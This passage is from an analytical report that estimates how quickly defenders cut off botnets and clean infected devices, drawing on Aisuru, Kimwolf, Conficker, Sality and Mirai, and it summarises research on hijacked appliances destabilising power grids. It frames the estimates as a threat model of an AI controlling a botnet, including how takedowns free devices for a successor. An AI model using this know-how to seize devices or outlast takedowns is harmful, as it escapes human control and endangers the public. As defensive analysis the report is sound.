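The gap between the seizure and 15 April is harder to interpret. Bitsight calls it a three-week blackout, although by its own dates the gap lasted closer to four weeks. The researchers could not connect to the botnet's servers during that time either, so an operator could have been sending commands unseen through a channel they had not yet found. In the week of 24 March, Bitsight counted 123 new server addresses as Aisuru's operators tried to get the botnet running again. The interruption may therefore have been much shorter than four weeks, at least for some devices.

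Attack commands are also an imperfect measure of how many devices an operator controls. Most of Aisuru's attacks lasted 60 seconds, which is typical of paid attacks, so a fall in commands could partly be due to customers leaving. Nobody seems to have published comparable counts of Aisuru's devices from before and after the seizure.

In March, Aisuru relied on a domain name ending in .su, the old Soviet Union's domain, which is run from Russia. A Russian registrar had sold the name. It stopped working around 27 March and was gone from the .su system by the 31st. According to Bitsight, the registrar and the registry deliberately suspended it, which an American warrant could not have compelled them to do. When the attacks resumed, the targets included another company in the registrar's corporate group.

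Kimwolf also survived in some form. Bitsight saw it in use by 5 June, 11 weeks after the seizure, and it was still trying to infect more devices on 7 July. CyberScoop's *Kimwolf botnet rebuilt to survive takedowns, researchers say* described a newer version whose control channel has no domain name that a registrar could cancel. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks found that this version had been active since February, a month before the seizure, so its existence alone doesn't prove that Kimwolf revived. They could not tell whether the original operators had written it or someone else was using the well-known name.

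Less has been published about the other two botnets, JackSkid and Mossad. Comcast, an American internet provider, and the equipment maker Nokia found that JackSkid's operators had moved to a similar control channel after the disruption. A newer botnet called Dysphoria also descends in part from JackSkid. *Botnet Rising Star*, by XLab and China's national computer emergency team, CNCERT, put Dysphoria's size at more than 200,000 devices, and Shadowserver's *Dysphoria Botnet Special Report* (2026) listed about 296,000 infected devices in August. The Justice Department had attributed only about 1,000 attacks to the Mossad botnet, compared with more than 200,000 to Aisuru, and little has appeared about Mossad since.

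The number of very large attacks rose after the operation, although it should have fallen if the operation had removed a large part of the world's attack capacity. Cloudflare (2026) stopped 935 attacks above one terabit per second in the first half of the year, 805 of them in the second quarter. That leaves 130 for the first quarter, nearly all of which came before the seizure. In the third quarter, the number fell 69 percent to 251, and Cloudflare (2026) suggested that the March operation might be part of the reason. The timing fits that explanation poorly, because attacks increased sixfold between the operation and the drop. The third-quarter number was also still almost twice that of the first quarter, when all four botnets were running.

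We can't tell from these counts what the takedown achieved. In the spring, attackers increasingly bounced traffic off other people's servers, a method that depends less on having millions of infected devices. War in Iran and other political events also gave them more reasons to attack. The second quarter might have been even worse without the takedown.

CNews' *Ликвидация ботнетов Aisuru и Kimwolf не позволила улучшить ситуацию с DDoS-атаками* (2026) reported a similar result in Russia, relaying an analysis by StormWall. Two months after the operation, StormWall found the DDoS situation there almost unchanged. The United States and Brazil were still the two largest sources of attack traffic. StormWall sells protection from DDoS attacks, so it has an interest in the threat looking undiminished.

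The March operation showed that police and companies in several countries can cut off the operators of millions of devices in a single day, and Aisuru, at least, never regained its former level of activity. But the interruption lasted weeks for Aisuru and at most 11 weeks for Kimwolf, and the wider supply of attacks seems to have fallen little.

### Going after the suppliers

Some botnets depend on a company that acts in the open, which gives defenders a more lasting target than a server. In July 2026, for example, the FBI seized hundreds of domain names tied to the residential proxy network NetNut. Google, meanwhile, disabled the accounts that NetNut used to control devices, set Android's built-in protection to warn users, and disabled apps that contained NetNut's software. The FBI needed legal authority to seize the domains, but Google could take all its steps under its own terms of service.

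When it announced these actions, Google estimated that they had reduced the pool of devices available to NetNut "by millions". *FBI, Google Take Down NetNut Proxy Network Used by Cyber Threat Actors* (Poireault, 2026) reported that the FBI's notice appeared on netnut.com while the company's main sales site, netnut.io, stayed online for a time. Some observers thought the FBI had seized the wrong domain. Others pointed out that the servers controlling the devices mattered more, and that investigators had dealt with those. NetNut also let other companies sell its network under their own brands, so customers of a service with a different name may have been using the same devices.

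XCPE is the botnet of TV boxes that Google traced to their manufacturer, Videostrong. In autumn 2026 Google took legal action against the botnet's domains and servers and banned Videostrong from making devices with Google's apps preinstalled. The Hacker News (2026) reported that more than 1.3 million devices lost contact with their servers in late October. Krebs quoted Synthient's Brundage as calling that figure "highly conservative". Google also expected the takedown to cut criminals off from at least 10 million more devices, because Videostrong's business partners distributed their own software through other channels too.

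The boxes had been on sale for several years before anyone cut them off. Their owners can't remove the malicious software, so anyone who restores a control channel can use the boxes again. Google's ban may do more about future boxes than the seizures do about existing ones, if buyers want Google's apps and Videostrong can't sell under another company's approval. It is too early to measure either effect.

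Google warned that the underlying market is "resilient" and that operators who lose one part of the chain quickly switch to another (Muncaster, 2026, *Police and Tech Firms Team Up to Dismantle XCPE Botnet*). Videostrong had installed NetNut's software on its boxes alongside that of several competitors, so a box whose connection NetNut can no longer sell could still earn money for another company.

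Suppliers can also help weaken a botnet without a seizure or warrant, and without anyone finding its operators. After Synthient disclosed in January 2026 how Kimwolf was spreading through residential proxy networks, dozens of proxy companies fixed the problem. Krebs credits this with breaking Kimwolf into much smaller pieces, whose attacks were easier for networks to handle. But Krebs on Security (2026) reported in March that several newer botnets had copied Kimwolf's methods and were competing for the same devices.

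### Arresting the operators

Police can also cut an operator off from a botnet by arresting the operator. An arrest takes longer than blocking a server because investigators have to connect an online name to a person and then find a country willing to make the arrest.

The alleged operator of Kimwolf was relatively easy to trace because he had reused email addresses and accounts. Krebs on Security (2026) publicly identified him on 28 February. Ontario police searched his home in Ottawa on 19 March and arrested him on 20 May, about nine months after the botnet's first known activity. American prosecutors charged him with aiding and abetting computer intrusion, and Canada later extradited him. No court has yet ruled on the charges. Krebs on Security says that he went on threatening the researchers who had helped to identify him even after it named him.

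He was already in custody when Bitsight saw Kimwolf trying to infect new devices in June and July. Someone else must have been running it by then, or running another botnet built from its software. Bitsight found that Kimwolf and Aisuru were using the same server for these attempts, which suggests that one group had access to both.

*‘Satori’ IoT Botnet Operator Pleads Guilty* (Krebs on Security, 2019) describes an earlier case that also involved several people. A 21-year-old from Washington state admitted helping to run Satori, a botnet of about 100,000 devices. He and at least two others worked on it between July 2017 and October 2018, and their botnets, which had various names, infected as many as 700,000 devices. Prosecutors charged him in August 2018, so he continued for some weeks after he knew they had identified him.

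Satori used the published source code of Mirai. Mirai's creators pleaded guilty in December 2017, but convicting them could not remove the code from circulation. In August 2026, almost ten years after the code appeared, Cloudflare blocked 57 petabytes of traffic that it classed as coming from Mirai botnets, about a fifth of all the network-level attack traffic it blocked that quarter.

In April 2026, police in 21 countries also tried to reduce demand for attacks. Operation PowerOFF targeted more than 75,000 customers of services that sell attacks, took down 53 domain names and led to four arrests. At least one of the services had worked with Kimwolf, according to Krebs on Security. Cloudflare recorded a peak in attack traffic in April and then a decline, which it said the operation may have caused.

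Arresting a botnet's operator disrupts it most when that person has knowledge or passwords that nobody else has. If several people share control, or the software is public, an arrest mainly changes who is in charge.

### Devices left for rivals

Cutting off an operator does not repair the weakness that let the operator in. Until someone fixes that weakness, any competitor who knows about it can take over the devices.

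The clearest case is Rapper Bot. After it was taken down in August 2025, Aisuru's operators took over its devices. Prosecutors had estimated that Rapper Bot had roughly 65,000 to 95,000 devices. If Aisuru had about 300,000 at the time, it could have grown by up to a third this way. XLab's published figures for Aisuru are too rough to confirm an increase of that size, so the evidence for the takeover is mainly the account of Netscout engineer Roland Dobbins.

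The takedown still did some good, since it brought Rapper Bot's alleged operator before a court and ended the service he was said to be selling. But it also removed the main competitor of a botnet that went on to set records.

The March 2026 operation created a similar opening on a larger scale. Four botnets that had been competing for the same devices lost their servers on the same day, and over the next five months Dysphoria reached almost 300,000 devices. Dysphoria was already active in the first quarter, and nobody has published evidence of how many of its devices came from the four older botnets. Some overlap is likely because Dysphoria descends from JackSkid and only a limited number of devices share the same weaknesses.

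An analyst should therefore treat the devices that a takedown frees as a possible addition to another operator's *N*, whether that operator is a criminal or an AI. A successful operation against a criminal botnet could leave millions of devices without an operator, and anyone who already knew how to reach them might need only days to take them over, as with Kimwolf's earlier recovery.

### How long the effects lasted

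The table gives the time from the first public or known sighting to the action. For NetNut nobody has published a clear starting date.

| Lever | Case | First sighting to action | Immediate effect | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocking domain names | Conficker, February 2009 | 10 weeks | Author lost access to most of the names | Nearly a million computers moved to a new version |
| Disconnecting a host | McColo, November 2008: Srizbi | about 17 months | Spam from all sources fell by about two-thirds | Operators regained control after two weeks, but never their old share of spam |
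| Disconnecting a host | McColo, November 2008: Rustock | about two years or more | As above | Operators moved it within days, and it lasted until 2011 |
| Blocking by a carrier | Aisuru and Kimwolf, to January 2026 | about 13 months for Aisuru | More than 550 servers blocked | Both still running in March |
| Court order | Waledac, February 2010 | 14 months | 277 domain names switched off | None in its old form; a similar botnet after 10 months |
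| Seizure and police action | Aisuru, March 2026 | 19 months | Observed attack commands fell to zero | Back within four weeks, at a third of the earlier rate |
| Seizure and police action | Kimwolf, March 2026 | 7 months | Servers and domain names seized | Active again within 11 weeks |
| Action against a supplier | NetNut, July 2026 | unknown | Millions fewer devices, by Google's estimate | No independent figures |
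| Action against a supplier | XCPE, late October 2026 | several years | More than 1.3 million devices cut off | Too early to know |
| Arrest | Alleged Kimwolf operator, May 2026 | 9 months | Suspect in custody | Kimwolf in use in June and July |

Apart from Conficker, every known delay is at least seven months. Botnets can reach most of their size in days or weeks once an operator has a working method, so defenders nearly always cut operators off after the fast growth was over. None of these cases is enough to support an estimate that defenders would cut off an AI within hours.

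Some of the delay, however, reflected defenders' priorities. Police often wait while they collect evidence for a trial, and companies have other work to do. Hurricane Electric cut McColo off about an hour after seeing what it was doing, and the Conficker registries organised themselves in weeks because they feared an attack on the internet itself. The table shows how quickly defenders have acted against criminals, so it is weaker evidence of how quickly they could act in an emergency.

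The cases are also a biased sample. Police forces and companies usually announce a successful takedown the same day, before anyone can know how long the effect will last, and they seldom announce failed attempts. Kimwolf had already come back from several disruptions in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *New Kimwolf Android botnet linked to a record-breaking DDoS attacks*. None of those disruptions was announced at a press conference. The table also omits any botnet that nobody managed to cut off, which would have the longest *C*.

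Recoveries are also easy to miss, because someone has to keep monitoring the botnet after news coverage ends. Bitsight could describe Aisuru's return in detail because its researchers had started recording commands a month before the seizure. US authorities disrupted Moobot in 2024, and the disruption might still be considered a success if someone had not left a server open to the public. Lake (2026), in *Open Directory Exposes Moobot Source Code and Ongoing Activity*, found evidence on that server that attacks were continuing more than two years after the disruption.

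Both gaps make defenders look better than they were, because they hide the longest delays and the quickest recoveries. A smaller bias runs in the other direction, because hosting companies and carriers routinely shut down many young botnets without ever reporting it. Those botnets would have very short values of *C*, but since they stayed small, they are weak evidence of how long it takes to stop one with a million devices.

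## Measuring how long devices stay infected, and what cleans them

*R*, the time until devices are clean, can refer to one device or to the whole infected population. In some botnets, a typical infection lasts a few hours, while the infected population lasts for years. Neither measures how long an operator can command the devices, because that depends on the control channel.

### Short infections in a stable botnet

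Hajime is a peer-to-peer botnet that appeared at about the same time as Mirai and infected many of the same devices. It had launched no known attacks by 2018. It is unusually easy to measure because each infection created its own cryptographic key, a long number that stayed the same when the device's address changed. In *Measurement and Analysis of Hajime, a Peer-to-peer IoT Botnet*, Herwig, Harvey and colleagues used these keys to follow individual infections from late January to the end of May 2018.

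For the first two months, the researchers found about 40,000 infected devices in any 20-minute interval. Yet the median infection lasted only 5.6 hours during ten days in March and 6.9 hours during ten days in April, and fewer than a quarter lasted more than a day. Over the four months, the researchers collected 10.5 million keys. The number of devices must have been much smaller, since a device got a new key each time it was reinfected or received certain updates.

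The botnet kept its size because roughly 2,000 new infections every 20 minutes replaced the ones that ended. When a botnet's size is steady, it equals the number of new infections per hour times the average number of hours an infection lasts. With 40,000 devices and 6,000 new infections an hour, the average infection lasts just under seven hours. The four-month total of keys implies about 3,500 new infections an hour, which gives an average of about 11 hours. Both averages are above the median, as expected when a minority of infections last for days.

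Adding cleanup to the logistic equation gives a rough idea of where such a botnet settles. If *μ* is the share of infected devices that lose the infection each hour, then

d*N*/d*t* = *r* × *N* × (1 − *N*/*K*) − *μ* × *N*,

and growth stops when *N* = *K* × (1 − *μ*/*r*). Take some made-up numbers: an *r* of 0.5 per hour and an average infection of ten hours, so that *μ* is 0.1. The botnet then settles at 80 percent of its ceiling. If owners restarted their devices twice as often, it would still settle at 60 percent. If they patched half the vulnerable devices instead, it would fall to 40 percent of the old ceiling or lower, because the remaining ones would also be harder to find. Restarts alone wipe out the infection only if devices lose it faster than they can pass it on.

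Restarts alone do not explain Hajime's short infections. Antonakakis and colleagues found that restarting a device removed Mirai, and Herwig and colleagues suspected that Hajime went through the same cycle of restart and reinfection. They could not observe restarts from outside, so they compared infections across countries. Earlier research had found that home routers restart about once a day in developing countries and about once a month in developed ones. If restarts ended most infections, those in the United States should have lasted longer than those in India and Brazil, but they were generally shorter, so something else must have ended many of them. Some infections that appeared to end may have continued, because Herwig and colleagues measured from the first sighting of a key to the last and could not always reach a device that was still infected.

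This turnover hardly matters to an operator who wants traffic from any 40,000 devices. It matters more to one who needs a particular machine at a particular time, since that machine may have dropped out an hour earlier. Infections may not stay short, though. In March 2018 Hajime's operator released an update meant to keep the infection running after a restart.

### Conficker after its author lost control

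Conficker is the best evidence on how long an infected population lasts without an operator. The Conficker Working Group had largely cut the worm's author off from the infected computers by early 2009, but they kept reporting to the defenders' sinkholes for years. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) analysed the sinkhole records for 62 countries from February 2009 to September 2014.

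They counted the average number of addresses per hour, which largely avoids the problem of changing addresses, and divided it by each country's number of broadband subscribers. They left out India, where many customers share an address, and Malaysia, where the data fluctuated too much. They also removed sudden drops that came from sinkholes going offline. For each country they then fitted a logistic curve up to the peak and an exponential decline after it:

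*N*(*t*) = *H*ₚ × e^(−*γ*(*t* − *t*ₚ)),

where *H*ₚ is the number infected at the peak, *t*ₚ is the date of the peak and *γ* is the rate of decline. The median *γ* was 0.009 per week, which means 37 percent fewer infections each year. At that rate the population halves about every 18 months and takes almost ten years to fall to 1 percent of its peak. In the slowest countries the decline was about 23 percent a year, and in the fastest it was over 50 percent.

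In most countries, Conficker infections kept rising after its author lost control, because the worm could spread without orders from anyone. The peaks cluster around the end of 2010, nearly two years later. Cutting a worm's control channel can therefore leave *N* still rising. About six years after Conficker appeared, nearly a million machines were still infected.

By then, several governments and industry groups had set up national anti-botnet centres, which typically collect reports of infections, pass them to internet providers and help customers clean their computers. Countries with such centres, including Germany, Japan and Australia, did not clean up Conficker noticeably faster than other countries. The difference had a p-value of 0.54, meaning that if the centres had no effect, a difference at least this large would turn up by chance more than half the time.

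The comparison is a little unfair to the centres. There were only a handful of them, so the test could miss a modest effect. Staff at the German centre, which opened in 2010, said that much of the country's response to Conficker came earlier. Some providers may also have ignored the reports because nobody was commanding the botnet any more. Asghari and colleagues think ignoring them was a mistake. They found that 15 percent of the addresses of GameOver Zeus, a newer criminal botnet, were also on the Conficker list. The overlap was 6 percent when they compared the lists day by day, which reduces the errors from changing addresses.

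Countries differed mainly in the height of the peak, which ranged from 0.01 percent of broadband subscribers to more than 1 percent. Part of this difference came from how many people used the vulnerable versions of Windows. After the researchers adjusted for that, a country's general level of digital development and its rate of unlicensed software use together explained 78 percent of the remaining variation. Other things equal, a country with a high rate of unlicensed software had a peak 5.5 times as high as one with a low rate. People with unlicensed copies of Windows often turn off automatic updates for fear of losing the software, so they miss the patches and automatic cleaning.

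These factors explain how many computers caught Conficker, but not how fast countries got rid of it. Cleanup speed correlated only weakly (0.26) with how quickly people replaced Windows XP and Vista. In many countries Conficker infections fell more slowly than use of those systems, so the computers still infected belonged disproportionately to people who kept old machines. An estimate of *R* based on the average owner will therefore be too short.

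### Sality's 23 years

Sality's operator kept control of the botnet for more than two decades, whereas Conficker's author lost control within months. Sality, a peer-to-peer botnet of Windows computers, dates from 2003 and had no central server for police to seize or carriers to disconnect. It spread by attaching itself to program files, which people carried to other computers on shared drives and USB sticks, so new infections kept appearing without any effort from the operator.

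*Dogged Russia-based botnet dismantled after 23-year run* (Kapko, 2026) reports that police in several countries had been working on the Sality case since 2017 and acted on 31 August 2026, together with the security company CrowdStrike. CrowdStrike's *Peer Pressure* (2026) explains that Sality's machines kept lists of other members and accepted new ones without checking who they were, so defenders could join the network and replace the real members on those lists with sinkholes. Most infected machines were behind firewalls, where the defenders could not contact them directly, but these also lost their real contacts when they next checked in. The operator could not easily fix this, because a new version of Sality would have had to compete with the old one for the same files.

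Authorities in the United States, Bulgaria, Hungary and Romania acted simultaneously against domains linked to Sality, according to the Justice Department's *Sality Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Takedown*. CrowdStrike says defenders used the same kind of method against GameOver Zeus in 2014 and Kelihos in 2017. So a peer-to-peer structure delays a takedown, sometimes for a very long time, but doesn't rule one out. But the method relied on weaknesses in a 20-year-old design, so it is weaker evidence about peer-to-peer botnets built today.

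Reports give very different sizes for Sality. Kapko writes that it infected more than 11 million devices, but CircleID's *International Operation Disrupts Sality Botnet After More Than Two Decades* explains that this number counts addresses over the botnet's whole life. Europol, the EU's police agency, put the peak at up to one million machines (The Sofia Globe, *Bulgaria takes part in global operation to disrupt Sality botnet*, 2026). Just before the operation to disrupt the botnet, slightly more than 15,000 machines were receiving malicious software through it. If the last two figures are comparable, Sality had already lost about 98 percent of its machines while its operator was still in control. Nobody seems to have measured the causes, though the disappearance of old Windows computers must account for some of the loss.

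The operation left Sality on the infected machines, and the non-profit Shadowserver Foundation is now working with internet providers to notify owners. CrowdStrike warns that other malware Sality had installed remains active. For the past eight years, Sality mainly installed a program that replaces the address in a cryptocurrency payment with one of the operator's. This program needs no further orders, so it can presumably keep redirecting payments. The formula for *H*(*t*) assumes that harm stops at *C*, which is wrong for devices that already have their instructions.

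### Why Mirai shrank

Mirai's population fell much faster than Conficker's. It had 200,000 to 300,000 devices in September 2016, peaked briefly at 600,000 in November, and was down to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017.

The decrease in infections was concentrated in certain networks. Between 21 September and 28 February, the number of infected devices on Telefónica Colombia's network fell by 38,589, or 98.5 percent. Infections fell by 90.2 percent at VNPT in Vietnam and by 80.2 percent at Claro, a Latin American carrier. These three carriers account for about 30 percent of the worldwide decrease. Restarting a device clears Mirai but leaves the device open to reinfection, so a lasting fall of this size suggests that the carriers took some action. Antonakakis and colleagues could only infer this from the numbers and don't know what the carriers did.

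Some of the missing devices may still have been infected, but with other malware. The researchers recognised infected devices by Mirai's characteristic traffic, which a device would have stopped sending if a rival such as Hajime had taken it over.

The evidence is better for the fall from the November peak. Deutsche Telekom patched its customers' routers soon after the outbreak that caused the peak. Infections still took a while to decline, possibly because routers had to restart before the patch took effect.

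Carriers can thus remove most infections from a network within months, at least when a restart clears the malware and the carrier can change the devices or the traffic reaching them. But other networks gained infections over the same period, and botnets built from Mirai's code were still a major source of attack traffic in 2026.

### Quarantining infected customers

Çetin, Gañán and colleagues (2019), in *Cleaning Up the Internet of Evil Things*, tested what an internet provider can achieve by dealing with customers individually. They worked with a European provider that had several million customers. Between November 2017 and April 2018, they randomly assigned 123 customers with Mirai infections to quarantine, an email warning or a control group that heard nothing for 14 days.

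Quarantined customers could reach only 41 domains, including those for security tools, webmail and online banking. Trying to visit any other site led to a page that explained the infection and listed steps to remove it. Customers could end the quarantine themselves by filling in a form about what they had done, unless the provider had already quarantined them twice within 30 days.

| Group | Customers | Clean after 14 days | Median infection |
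|---|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | 40 | 92% | 26 hours |
| Email only | 40 | 77% | 74 hours |
| No warning | 43 | 74% | 66 hours |
| Business customers, no warning (not randomised) | 62 | 58% | 198 hours |

The researchers counted a customer as clean only if no sign of infection appeared for a further 21 days. Otherwise, they might have counted a device as clean when it had only been quiet for a few days.

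Most of the 92 percent would probably have been clean without quarantine, given that 74 percent of the control group were. The share still infected shows the benefit more clearly, at 8 percent with quarantine and 26 percent without. Email had no measurable effect, and only half of the emailed customers interviewed later remembered the message. The groups were small, so the size of the benefit is uncertain. The median of 26 hours may also be somewhat too low, because a quarantined device drops out of the researchers' data whether or not it is clean, though an operator can't do much with a device in quarantine.

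The cleaned devices mostly stayed clean, and nobody has a good explanation for this. Of 97 customers whom the provider had quarantined earlier in 2017, only five showed signs of infection again in the next five months. In the laboratory, however, when the researchers restarted seven vulnerable devices and reconnected them to the internet, six became infected again. The average time to reinfection ranged from two to 47 minutes, depending on the device.

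Interviews with customers partly explain how devices were cleaned. Of the 60 who remembered reading the warning, 22 said they had disconnected a device such as a camera or recorder, and one claimed to have thrown it away. Others had reset their router, which can protect the devices behind it. About a third of quarantined customers told the provider that they had run antivirus software on their PC, which does not clean an infected camera. None of these actions explain why most devices in the control group also stayed clean for at least three weeks. That result is hard to reconcile with Hajime, where the researchers suspected constant reinfection. Reinfection may be common in some networks and rare in others. If so, an analyst should not apply one country's value of *μ* to another.

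The business customers are the most relevant group for *a*, the share of devices with actuators. Their infections typically lasted three times as long as those of the control group. Çetin and colleagues suggest that businesses restart equipment less often because they need it to keep running. The same would be true of many industrial controllers, but the researchers identified none among the infected devices. The devices they identified were mainly cameras, recorders, storage units and routers.

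Internet providers are well placed to clean up infected devices on a large scale, because more than 87 percent of the Mirai addresses in the researchers' worldwide data belonged to consumer broadband networks. But the provider in the experiment acted only on daily reports from Shadowserver, which covered roughly a tenth of the infected addresses the researchers could see on its network. Quarantine is also expensive and unpopular. About half of the quarantined customers contacted the help desk. Of the 97 in the earlier group, 18 complained that they could not work and five threatened to cancel their contracts. The provider pays these costs, while much of the benefit goes to attack targets on other networks.

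### Removing infections by court order

Governments can sometimes remove malware without waiting for owners to act. Chinese state hackers used malware called PlugX to control Windows computers, and researchers at the French security company Sekoia found they could send infected computers a command to delete it. Starting in August 2024, the FBI obtained nine warrants to use this command on computers in the United States. By the time the last warrant expired on 3 January 2025, the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks, according to the Justice Department.

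French authorities coordinated a similar effort abroad. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for data on their infections, 22 showed interest in removing them remotely and ten went ahead. They sent 59,475 removal commands to 5,539 addresses.

Security Affairs reports about 2.5 million PlugX infections in more than 170 countries. Even if every command had cleaned a different computer, the two efforts together would have cleaned about 64,000, or less than 3 percent. The share could be higher if the total counts some computers more than once under different addresses. PlugX can also survive on USB sticks and reinfect computers from them, so the researchers did not expect to eradicate it.

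The main legal obstacle is that the command changes a computer without its owner's permission. Sekoia left the decision to each country's authorities for this reason, and a warrant from an American court covers only computers in the United States. The Record reported that the Justice Department delayed public disclosure of the PlugX operation from August until January. Owners could therefore have gone months without knowing that the FBI had sent commands to their computers. The FBI notified them through their internet providers.

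Some commenters on the blog post *FBI Deletes PlugX Malware from Thousands of Computers* (Schneier, 2025) objected to the operation, which a court had approved. One argued that only an emergency with no other reasonable remedy could justify it, and that malware which had been around for years was no emergency. That objection would carry little weight against an attack in progress, which is the case that matters most for an AI. Another commenter, replying to a proposal to disconnect the victims instead, pointed out that this would leave the computer infected and cut off everything else in the house.

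The FBI has used the same power on routers, usually making changes that owners can undo. In the 2024 operation against Moobot, it copied and deleted malicious and stolen files and blocked remote access to the routers until owners could secure them. The Justice Department says the FBI also temporarily collected data on where traffic was going, but not its content. In April 2026, the FBI reset routers in more than 23 states because Russian military intelligence had been using them to intercept traffic. The Justice Department says owners can reverse those changes with a factory reset. It has not published the number of routers.

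Reversible changes are easier to justify to a judge, but they make the cleanup less durable. After the operation against the KV botnet in early 2024, the Justice Department warned that a router could be reinfected if its owner restarted it without taking further protective steps. A value of *R* based on such an operation should allow for some devices becoming vulnerable again.

### Separating control from infection

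The rule for an estimator is to give *C* and *R* separate values, because control can end in a day while the infected population lasts for years. After a takedown, the original operator's *N* may drop to almost nothing. The number of devices open to a successor declines much more slowly. If it declines exponentially from the date of the takedown, the number of harmful machines within a successor's reach is

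*N*(*C*) × e^(−*γ*(*t* − *C*)) × *a* × *h*.

At Conficker's median rate, three million infected devices would fall to 1.9 million after one year and about 290,000 after five. This estimate is optimistic for a worm, which may keep spreading after the takedown, as Conficker did. It could be too pessimistic for routers and cameras that lose their infection when restarted, if nothing reinfects them. For the XCPE television boxes, whose owners cannot remove the malware, *R* is the length of time people keep the boxes plugged in.

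## Judging whether hijacked appliances could disturb a power grid

The formula for *H*(*t*) does not fit appliances that are harmless individually but could together disturb a power grid. They are also the only case in which researchers have worked out what a botnet of actuators could do at scale, though only in simulations. In *BlackIoT*, Soltan, Mittal and Poor (2018) predicted that hijacked appliances could black out most of a country. In *Not Everything is Dark and Gloomy*, Huang, Cardenas and Baldick (2019) replied that the grid's automatic protections would usually prevent this.

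### How a grid keeps its balance

Grids store very little electricity, so power stations have to produce almost exactly what customers are using at every moment. Most use heavy rotating generators, whose speed corresponds to the grid's frequency (60 hertz in North America, 50 in most other places). When demand suddenly exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. When supply exceeds demand, they speed up. Either change can damage the generators if it goes too far.

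Several things normally stop the grid's frequency from changing too much. The momentum of the rotating machines, called inertia, slows any change. Within seconds, automatic controls adjust how much the generators produce, and over the following minutes reserve generators start up. Operators of large grids must also follow the "N-1" rule, which requires the grid to keep working after it loses any single component, such as a power station or a transmission line. Following this rule means always having some spare capacity.

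If the spare capacity runs out, other protections act without waiting for a person. Huang and colleagues modelled four of them:

- Load shedding disconnects groups of customers, chosen in advance, when the frequency falls too low. It spares hospitals and other critical users.
- Generator protection disconnects a generator if the frequency could damage it.
- Overcurrent protection disconnects a transmission line that is carrying too much current.
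- Voltage protection acts when the voltage at some point in the grid is too high or too low.

Load shedding restores the balance by cutting demand. The other three mainly protect equipment and can make a shortage worse. When an overloaded line disconnects, for example, its power shifts to other lines, which may then overload too. This chain of events, called a cascading failure, can turn a local fault into a blackout across several regions.

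### The 2018 prediction

Soltan told the Princeton Alumni Weekly that the idea came from conversations about Mirai, when he wondered what would happen if all those devices used a lot of power. Most earlier research on grid attacks had looked at power companies' control systems. The Princeton researchers looked instead at customers' air conditioners, water heaters and ovens, which have much weaker protection. They assumed that the attacker already controlled the appliances and studied only how the grid would respond.

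Soltan and colleagues simulated a simplified, nine-junction model of the western North American grid and a much more detailed model of the Polish grid, based on public data from 2008. In the small model, a very large jump in demand made every generator disconnect. Causing that jump would take tens of thousands of appliances. In the Polish model, a far smaller proportional increase, which would take a few hundred thousand air conditioners, started a cascading failure that cut off 86 percent of demand. They also found that hijacked appliances could raise the cost of running a grid without causing a blackout, because operators would have to buy power from expensive reserve generators.

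The paper acknowledges that its public data may not match real grids and that it did not fully model the controls that contain a failure once it begins, so the cascades "may only reflect the worst case scenario".

### What the missing protections changed

Huang and colleagues used a model of a real regional grid in North America with more than 5,000 junctions. The Princeton team had simulated the first seconds of a disturbance on one grid and the later power flows on another. Huang's team simulated both on the same grid, so that load shedding in the first seconds could affect the transmission lines afterwards. They also accounted for how long an overloaded line can keep running before its protection disconnects it.

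With these changes, the small increase that had brought down most of the Polish model did not trigger any protection. Huang and colleagues were surprised that it had ever caused a cascade. They point out that Texas keeps enough reserve to survive losing two nuclear units at once, which is several times the size of such an increase. They suggest that the Polish model did not satisfy the N-1 rule. If so, the most alarming result of 2018 came from modeling a grid that was already unsafe, at least as the public data represented it.

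They then tried much larger increases in demand. After an increase equivalent to more than eight million air conditioners, 5 percent of demand was automatically disconnected and the grid was then stable. The largest increase would have required about 24 million air conditioners. It did not cause a total blackout, although a proportionally equal increase had disconnected every generator in the nine-junction model.

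These numbers are far larger than those from 2018, partly because of the protections and partly because the grid is larger. The same percentage of demand is hundreds of times as many appliances in a large regional grid as in a nine-junction model. An estimate given as a number of hijacked appliances is therefore meaningless without the size of the grid.

The damage in the reply was still substantial. In the most extreme increase, load shedding disconnected a quarter of all demand. Huang and colleagues call such outages "controlled", which accurately describes how they happen, but people would still lose power. The grid also began to split into islands, each more vulnerable to the next failure. The main advantage over a total blackout is that operators would not have to restart the whole grid, which can take days.

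The two papers agree that somebody who controlled enough appliances could cut off many customers. They disagree about how many appliances that takes and whether the failure would then spread by itself. The reply is more convincing on both points because it models more of what a grid does. But it assumes that the hijacked appliances are spread evenly over the grid, that operators follow the N-1 rule, and that every protection works as intended, though some past blackouts began when a misconfigured device failed to act.

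### Chargers, batteries and solar panels

Alvaro Cardenas, who co-wrote the 2019 reply, later weakened its conclusion in *MaDIoT 2.0* (Shekari, Cardenas and Beyah, 2022). The paper found that an attacker with extra knowledge of the grid and its current state could do more damage than the earlier work had suggested. The 2019 reply was reassuring partly because it assumed an attacker who knew little.

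Anyone estimating whether hijacked appliances could disturb a power grid should state how much they assume the attacker knows about the grid, since that knowledge may matter as much as the number of appliances.

Electric vehicle chargers are the most obvious addition to the list of appliances since 2018. *Destabilizing Power Grid and Energy Market by Cyberattacks on Smart Inverters* (Hui, Karumba and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier study of chargers in New York City found the attack infeasible with the number of electric vehicles then on the road. That conclusion will not stay true indefinitely. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (2026) describes the exposure as growing as more chargers and other high-power loads come online.

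*Load-Altering Attacks Against Power Grids* (Maksud and Lakshminarayana, 2025) used a model of Britain's transmission network published by its operator, whereas most earlier studies had used artificial test grids. Adding large batteries that respond to a change in frequency within about a second let the simulated grid absorb a larger jump in demand before it had to disconnect customers. Operators in Britain, California and Australia already pay for such services, mainly because wind and solar power provide less inertia than conventional power stations. The batteries therefore partly replace the protection that grids lose as inertia falls.

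Solar panels may be the bigger change. A panel feeds the grid through an inverter, which converts its output into the form the grid uses. Many inverters are connected to the internet. Raymaker, Asiamah and colleagues (2026), in *Grid Trouble in Paradise*, found more than 66,000 solar devices, including inverters and monitoring equipment, that anyone on the internet could reach. They argue that an attacker who controls generation needs orders of magnitude fewer devices than one who controls demand, partly because inverters can also disturb the voltage. In their simulation, the effects of an attack ranged from poor power quality to damaged equipment and outages.

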